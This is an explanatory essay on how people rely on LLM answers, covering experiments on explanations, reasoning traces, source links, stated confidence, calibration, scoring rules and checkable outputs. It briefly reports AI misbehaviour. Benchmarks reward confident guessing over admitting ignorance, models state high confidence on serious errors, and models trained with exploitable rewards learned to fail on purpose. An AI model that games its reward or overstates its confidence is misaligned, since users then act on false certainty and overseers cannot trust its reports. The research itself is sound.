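In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers appeared alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, which supported right and wrong answers alike.

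When Theta gave a right answer with nothing else, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time. When it added an explanation, that fell to 28%. For wrong answers, it fell from 65% to 28%. People also rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and they rated explained answers about the same whether they were right (5.52 on average) or wrong (5.51).

Explanations also raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high with or without explanations because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed. The increase was larger for right answers, but they report no statistically significant difference between the two increases.

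The general pattern predates chatbots. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations are correct. The explanations in that research were mostly things like highlighted features and importance scores. Readers might hope to learn more from a reasoning trace, because it can include the doubts and false starts that a polished explanation leaves out.

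### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Every correct judgement earned a 25-cent bonus.

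Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four each also saw either the full reasoning trace, a short summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, with a person's acceptance as the signal.

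| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Explanation arguing that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw traces accepted right answers much more often than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers about as often (54.0% against 54.2%). If the traces had only persuaded, acceptance of wrong answers should have gone up too. Traces and two-sided explanations were about equally good at helping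 people tell right answers from wrong ones, with gaps of 21.0 and 20.8 points between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only format that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But the summaries also did both, by smaller margins. The conclusion best fits the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points and of wrong ones by almost 4, though even these increases were far from equal.

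None of these ratios is high enough to help the patient much. Even the highest, 1.44, would raise her odds only from 4:1 to about 5.8:1, and she needed 50:1 before taking the tablet.

### What 25 people can establish

If 25 people each judge four wrong answers and accept the answer in 54% of those 100 judgements, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 64%. The difference between two such groups is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. The nearly identical acceptance rates for wrong answers with and without traces are therefore compatible both with traces doing no harm and with traces raising acceptance by 10 points. The experiment provides little evidence that traces mislead people, but it doesn't refute that claim.

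Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points, but that is also well within the range of chance. The only large effects are the rises of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers, with traces and with one-sided explanations, and those barely exceed their margin of error of about 13 points. That margin is too narrow, because it treats all the judgements as independent, when each person made eight of them and four of the eight problems were the same for everybody. Researchers would need about 180 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 47%.

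Splitting the groups further makes the numbers even less reliable. The participants most like the patient are those who said they couldn't solve the problem. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 56.7% with two-sided explanations, and 58.9% with traces. A difference of two points is not a good reason to prefer traces for such users.

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which the answering model had produced itself.

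The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how often explanations seemed helpful for right and wrong answers. One-sided explanations seemed helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so seeming helpful was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Traces seemed helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. People nevertheless relied heavily on whether a trace seemed helpful. When a trace for a wrong answer did, they accepted the answer about 84% of the time, compared with about 22% when it didn't. This fits Nguyen's account well, although people may also have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

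### Arguing both sides

To produce a two-sided explanation, Palod and colleagues asked a model why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each. They compare this to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. Ending with objections also helps keep readers from feeling that the matter is settled.

Every answer, right or wrong, gets a case against it, so only the quality of the objections can be evidence of a mistake. In one example, the AI system had correctly evaluated an integral. The objections to its answer were that a sign error at one step would have led to a different option, and that somebody might forget a factor of one half. They identified no such error in the solution. A careful reader could notice that these were only possible mistakes and be somewhat reassured, but a less careful reader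 might only become more doubtful about everything.

General doubt doesn't seem to explain the result, at least on average. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. If a larger experiment confirmed this, it would mean that two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

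Whether two-sided explanations are worth using would still depend on how accurate the system is. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and people accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment. For every 1,000 answers, people who saw two-sided explanations would accept about 4 fewer wrong answers than people who saw traces, but would reject about 69 more right ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about a dangerous combination of medicines, but not for most everyday questions. In nearly all these experiments, the AI system is wrong half the time, which makes it easier to measure how people handle errors but exaggerates how often they would encounter them.

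### When the user knows something the system doesn't

A patient may have information the system lacks. Perhaps one of the medicines made her faint last year and she didn't think to mention it. Ideally, the system's reasoning would help her notice that it hadn't taken this into account.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined who was worth hiring. The AI system saw only education and experience. Participants saw the same two ratings for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20 they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the system could not see it. Participants made each decision alone first, then saw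 the system's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning with the recommendation, one saw brief reasoning and one saw longer reasoning.

Once people had the extra information, they agreed with the system 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The researchers designed the task so that people with all three ratings would be more accurate than the system, which gave them good reason to overrule it more often. Agreement fell in all groups after they got the extra information, by 11.5 points without reasoning and about 9 points with it.

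When the personality ratings were added, accuracy rose by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. That is probably right, but the figures somewhat overstate the effect. By their account, showing reasoning had modestly raised accuracy while people and the system had the same information, so part of the 3.2-point gap between no reasoning and extensive reasoning may reflect a higher starting accuracy.

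The format of the reasoning may matter too. These participants read a tidied version of a Gemini model's reasoning, in which every line of thought ended at the system's recommendation. The longer version added two more lines of thought that reached the same recommendation. Palod and colleagues' participants read raw traces, which may give a reader more to doubt. A useful next study would test how people with private information respond to raw traces, or to a short note listing what the system did not consider.

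### Missing steps and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of the reasoning people saw, whereas the experiments so far varied whether they saw any. The researchers showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had damaged the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then reported whether they saw an error, agreed with the verdict and would trust the system with similar judgements.

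People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Missing steps, the hardest of these faults to notice, also seem to be the most common in practice. Park and colleagues used a language model to examine the reasoning of six AI models on such scenarios, and it flagged missing steps in about 56–68% of their explanations.

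People who missed an error reacted almost as if they had read a sound explanation. On seven-point scales, their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for sound explanations. Among people who spotted the error, agreement averaged 3.30 and trust 1.99. People weren't randomly assigned to spot or miss the error, so these figures don't prove that spotting an error lowers trust. People who dislike a verdict may look harder for flaws in the reasoning.

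Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations with no errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which people already found hardest to notice.

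Asking another AI model to look for missing steps is of limited help because it also flags many sound explanations. When given a general request to find errors, a model caught 31% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. Describing the three kinds of fault raised the catch rate to 79% without more false alarms, which made the model about four times as likely to flag a faulty explanation as a sound one. When asked specifically about missing steps, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations, so it was only 1.8 times as likely to flag a faulty one.

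Better presentation might help people find faults in a model's reasoning. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned long reasoning traces into interactive diagrams with a summary of each stage, and 18 participants understood the model's reasoning better and with less effort than when they read the raw text. But following a trace is a different skill from noticing what it leaves out. If Nguyen is right about clarity, researchers should also check whether easier reading makes people stop questioning the reasoning sooner.

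### Sources, contradictions and reminders

Kim and colleagues found two features that made people less likely to accept wrong answers. People can use both without knowing much about the subject, and the evidence is clearest for links to sources.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
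| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. The ratio was still close to 1, but it started well below 1 because the questions were chosen to mislead. Adding an explanation to the links undid much of the benefit, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 points. People with links also wanted to ask a follow-up question more often after wrong answers (47%) than after right ones (34%), whereas people with only an explanation showed no such difference.

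Only about 28% of people opened a link when there was no explanation. If the links affected only those people, their acceptance of wrong answers must have fallen by about 36 points. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often see that it contradicted Theta, though worse links would presumably help less.

The other feature was inconsistency. In one explanation, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Simple arithmetic shows that the share is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The contradictions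 arose naturally and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed. However, a smaller study by Si and colleagues also found that inconsistencies can reduce overreliance.

A plain reminder to check may help as well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult questions alone, then gave them right or wrong advice from GPT-4o and let them change their answers. They compared ordinary advice with advice with a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Their main measure was in effect the likelihood ratio of acceptance.

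The alternatives mostly made people rely less on the advice in general. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and only on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. This is slightly odd because the same disclaimer appeared under every piece of advice, so it didn't indicate which advice was wrong. Perhaps it prompted readers to check answers they would otherwise have accepted. Checking could help with a logic problem, where everything needed to find the mistake is on the page, but not with the other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. The logic task used only two questions, though, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer they see every day.

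Of these designs, links to good sources have the best evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them accept more answers. Two-sided explanations may also help, and the disclaimer did on one task, but both results need larger tests. Raw traces looked better than their critics allow in the one experiment that tested them. Tidied reasoning led people to defer to a system that they knew was missing something important. One-sided explanations have the weakest evidence, because they consistently made people more willing to accept an answer without helping them much to judge it. The patient would therefore do better to open one of the two links than to reread the page of reasoning.

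## Stated confidence and when it helps

The answer about the medicines also came with "95% sure". Anyone with enough answers can test a percentage by counting how many are right, which they can't do with a page of reasoning. If 950 of every 1,000 answers with this label are right, the figure is accurate. It may still be of little use to the patient, because an accurate figure can be just as high when the answer is wrong.

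Researchers measure two properties of stated confidence. The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at each level. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. The second is discrimination, which means that stated confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

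### Three systems that are right 70% of the time

Suppose three systems each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first always states 70% confidence. The second states 95% on half its answers and 45% on the rest, and is right at those rates. The third always states 95%.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.1475 |
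| Always 95% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.2725 |

To find the calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

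The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The system that always states 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The system with two levels scores 0.0475 on its confident half and 0.2475 on the other half, which average 0.1475. The system that always states 95% scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725.

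A user of the always-70% system knows how accurate it is overall, but not which answers to check. With the two-level system, she can act on the confident half of the answers and look up the rest. That system attaches "95%" to about 68% of its right answers and 8% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8. For the other systems, the ratio is 1. The always-95% system is the dangerous one, because a user who believes the figure expects one error in 20 answers and gets six.

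Overstated confidence is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Once someone has counted the errors of the always-95% system, users can read "95%" as "70%", and it becomes as useful as the always-70% system. But no conversion would help them tell which of its answers are wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports a real case of useful but badly calibrated figures. The average probability that a small model had assigned to the words of each answer, used as a confidence figure, had a calibration error of 0.36 but an AUC of 0.72. A version trained to state its confidence had a calibration error of only 0.03 but discriminated slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.69.

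The patient needed odds better than 50 to 1 before taking the tablet, which means a probability above 98%. Even a perfectly calibrated "95% sure" gives odds of only 19 to 1, so she should not take it based on that figure alone.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The Brier score is proper. If the true probability is p and the system states q, its expected score is

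p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Stating a different figure changes only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. For the always-95% system, that term is (0.95 − 0.7)² = 0.0625, so its score is worse than the always-70% system's by that amount.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose researchers scored the gap between confidence and outcome without squaring it. A system with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected gap of 0.42 if it stated 70%, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

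Most tests of AI models don't score confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever it has any chance of being right. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

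Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)L > 0

which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). To make t the confidence above which a model should answer, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L. This gives a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The patient considers a bad reaction 50 times worse than a night of pain, so her penalty L is 50 and her threshold t is about 98%. A system given this threshold should answer her only if it is at least that sure, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. But people rarely mention a threshold when they ask a question.

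In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that penalizing errors can change which model scores higher. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer rather than knowing less.

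They also tested four stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the scoring rules. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still answered far too many. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

One simple precaution was to have the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Without stated penalties, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. But when one point was deducted for each error, it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

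### Training with a confidence reward

Developers can also use scoring rules in training. Much of the training of reasoning models consists of letting the model attempt a problem and rewarding it if the answer is right. Damani and colleagues had their model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

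The first term is necessary because a model could otherwise get a perfect Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of success would earn −0.21 on average, which is worse than the zero for deliberate failure. With both terms, a calibrated model's expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is its chance of being right. The honest attempt then earns 0.49 on average, and the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

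Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this trick. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses which rewards a model can exploit in this way. One such reward adds a correctness point to the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. Under that reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, so failing deliberately scores higher. In the paper's experiments, models trained with exploitable rewards sometimes learned to fail on purpose.

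Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalty t/(1 − t). Stating 80% confidence is like answering in every quiz with a threshold below 80% and declining in the rest. Adding up the scores across all possible thresholds, with more weight on the low ones, gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

Their results on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and on six other sets of questions, were as follows.

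| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | AUC, trained task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate, but its stated confidence then did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the combined reward, the model was almost as accurate, and its calibration error nearly disappeared on the trained task. On other tasks, a calibration error of 0.21 remained, which is large enough that answers given with 95% confidence could be right only about 75% of the time.

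Discrimination carried over much better, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.69, so a developer who moves such a model to a new field may only need enough test questions to correct its confidence figures. However, the model had only 7 billion parameters, and an AUC of 0.68 is still modest. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, whose main score penalises wrong answers. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On one of the firm's 2026 leaderboards, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score, at 44 compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.1.

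Strong models can differ a lot in what they do when they don't know the answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* reports that, of the questions each model did not answer correctly, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 88% instead of declining, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 48%. Both models date from 2025.

This figure, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right and 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%, although only 12% of its responses are wrong. Another model gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72, so its rate is 8/80, or 10%. Yet when the first model gives an answer, it is right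 87% of the time, compared with 71% for the second.

A very weak model can therefore have an excellent rate by declining almost everything. On the same 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belongs to a model with about a billion parameters. The rate is still important because it measures whether the system gives any sign when it doesn't know the answer. But a patient who already has an answer needs to know how often the system is right when it does answer.

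Declining to answer is also a coarse confidence signal, with only two levels. Finer signals have done poorly in several medical tests. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 scored 78.8% after an adjustment for lucky guesses, but its reported confidence had no significant correlation with whether it was right. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a correlation of at most 0.124, and the models presented 88.4% of the most serious errors with high confidence. These models are at least a generation old, so current ones may do better. But the neurology result shows that a model can be good at a subject while its stated confidence gives no useful indication of which answers are wrong.

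Models may also have information that their stated confidence leaves out. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared several older models' stated confidence with the probabilities they computed for their answers. The computed probabilities had better (lower) Brier scores for every model, though for GPT-4o, one of the largest, the scores were close, at 0.09 for computed probabilities and 0.10 for stated confidence.

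Users can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's stated confidence. In a trivia task in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, most models were overconfident, but one Claude model was underconfident. The people who took the same test were poorly placed to correct the models, since their confidence in an individual answer was close to random as a guide to whether it was right.

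### What users make of it

A well-calibrated confidence signal helps only if it reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. Some saw each answer with the model's ordinary explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

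The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who had only the explanations managed 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and those with only the answer and a statement of confidence about 9. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54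 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the idea that length adds to the feeling of clarity.

People therefore respond to words of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by analysing only the cases in which it did. In those cases, people judged the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a developer who put "I am sure" before every answer would presumably raise people's confidence just as effectively, including in wrong answers.

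Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers in the multiple-choice experiments more accurate. They rarely knew the subject. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues similarly found that showing the confidence of an older kind of AI system helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not by itself improve their decisions.

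A warning is more useful to someone who has a safe alternative. The people in these experiments had to choose an answer, so when they knew the model was unsure, they could only fall back on their own guess. The patient, by contrast, can wait to take the tablet and ask a pharmacist in the morning.

She also has to separate how likely the answer is to be right (p) from how sure she needs to be (t). Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One reported trusting ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would not matter, but 70–80% when the information had to be correct. The caution is sensible, but an answer doesn't become less likely to be right because more depends on it. The stakes should change the threshold t but not the estimate of p.

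### Telling users about a system's limits

Another approach is to explain a system's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura and colleagues tried this in their skin-lesion experiment, where each prediction included one score for how likely the lesion was to be cancerous and another for how reliable the prediction was. One group saw no examples in the introduction. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

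Only this last disclosure had a fairly reliable effect on how well people's ratings matched the system's performance, and only when they rated individual predictions. The result also depended on the measure of performance used. For trust ratings, the effect was statistically significant in three of six comparisons with the group that saw no examples. Ratings of the system as a whole showed no lasting effect once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were to begin with.

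The set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched performance, while the introduction added about 3%. People also didn't improve over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues had expected them to, but participants weren't told which predictions were correct, and it is hard to see how they could have learned when to trust the system without that information.

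The patient is in much the same position. She learns a little about one answer if she takes the tablet and feels fine, and nothing if she doesn't take it.

### What an average can hide

Good average calibration can hide poor results for one group, just as good overall accuracy can. Suppose a system labels 1,000 answers about medicines "90% sure", and 900 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. But 100 of the questions came from patients with kidney failure, and the system answered only 54% of those correctly, compared with 94% of the other 900. The "90% sure" label therefore greatly overstated the system's accuracy for patients with kidney failure.

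Developers can look for such problems by measuring calibration separately for each topic and each group of users, but not for every combination, because the groups quickly become too small. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that separate measurement matters, since their model's calibration error was seven times larger on unfamiliar tasks than on the one it was trained on.

A single user can't measure a system's calibration herself. A system that gets a "95% sure" answer wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in 20 such answers should be wrong. She also learns almost nothing from a correct answer, because a system whose "95%" really means 85% will usually be right too. A correct answer is only about 1.1 times as likely (0.95/0.85) from the calibrated system as from the overconfident one.

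Even 20 answers aren't enough to tell the two systems apart reliably. A calibrated system would make at most one error in 20 about 74% of the time, and the system that is really right 85% of the time would do so about 18% of the time. The patient's threshold is 98%, so she needs to detect an even smaller difference. Someone would have to check roughly 200 answers marked "98% sure", on questions like hers, to tell reliably whether they are right 98% of the time or only 95%. She is unlikely to ask that many in her life, so she can rely on the figure on her screen only if someone independent has checked enough answers.

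## Answers that can be checked

The patient may be able to check the answer against a leaflet, even though she can't check the claim "95% sure". A checkable output is an answer accompanied by material that lets someone test it with less effort than producing it from scratch.

Some answers take less work to check than to find, because the checker can skip the solver's failed attempts. Someone who wants to factorise 8,051 by hand might divide it by each prime number in turn, and the first 22 would fail. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a completed grid only requires comparing it with the printed clues and confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A mathematician may search for a proof for years, while a reader only has to confirm that each step follows.

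Nobody has proved that finding an answer has to take much longer than checking one. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. One informal version, from Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies*, is whether trying every possibility is sometimes essentially the best anyone can do.

One answer to a question may also be easy to check while the opposite answer is hard. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there is usually no comparably short proof that a sudoku has none.

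### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check an answer when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 50, so a check that costs 20 is worth making. The two sides are equal when p is 2%. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, the same check would cost more than it saved.

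Few checks catch every error, so the left side should also be multiplied by the share of errors that the check would catch. A check that catches only 30% of them saves 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, which is less than 20. If a user takes p from an overconfident system that states 99% when it is right 95% of the time, she will skip a check that she should have made.

The rule assumes that the patient would otherwise act on the answer, which isn't always true. She considers a bad reaction 50 times worse than a night of pain, so if there is a 95% chance that the tablet is safe and she can't check, she shouldn't take it. A perfect check would let her take it in the 95% of cases where it is safe. The check is therefore worth 0.95 nights of pain to her, not the 2.5 that the rule gives. That still far outweighs the few minutes it takes to read a leaflet.

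### The argument that explanations help by making answers checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's recommendation. Their standard for help is complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

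1. An explanation improves decisions only if it leads people to accept more right recommendations or reject more wrong ones.
2. An account of how the AI reached its recommendation seldom does this, because the AI can be wrong for a believable reason, or right despite a bad explanation.
3. An explanation that makes the recommendation cheap to test does, because wrong recommendations tend to fail the test.
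4. Most tasks that researchers have studied, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, offer no such test, whatever the explanation looks like.
5. So explanations seldom produce complementary performance, and when they do it is because they allow verification.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system's answer is only that there is a way through, a person has to believe it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit barely helps, because she would still have to find the routes to the other two. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help.

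An AI system can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as people can check its answers. In one example, two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time. They get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when its answer is right. If they accept its right answers and sort the other images themselves, Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's to 55%. If they couldn't check its answers, both should ignore it.

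As evidence, Fok and Weld classified 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and only three showed complementary performance. In those three, people may have done just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score.

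The split is striking, at five out of five against none clearly out of 24, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the experimental results were already public. Some of these decisions look close. For example, two of the experiments used written rationales to help people with multiple-choice questions about long texts, but only the one with interactive rationales was counted as allowing verification. The tasks also differ in many ways besides checkability, so a fairer test would vary how easy the answer is to check within a single task.

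Later experiments mostly fit Fok and Weld's thesis. In the experiment with the invented system Theta, links helped people reject wrong answers, but explanations alone did not. Full reasoning traces may be an exception, but the groups in the exam-problem experiment were too small to settle it. Wording that matches a model's confidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones without letting them verify anything, so it is a clearer exception if that is the only aim. But it didn't improve people's own answers, so it doesn't count against the thesis as Fok and Weld state it.

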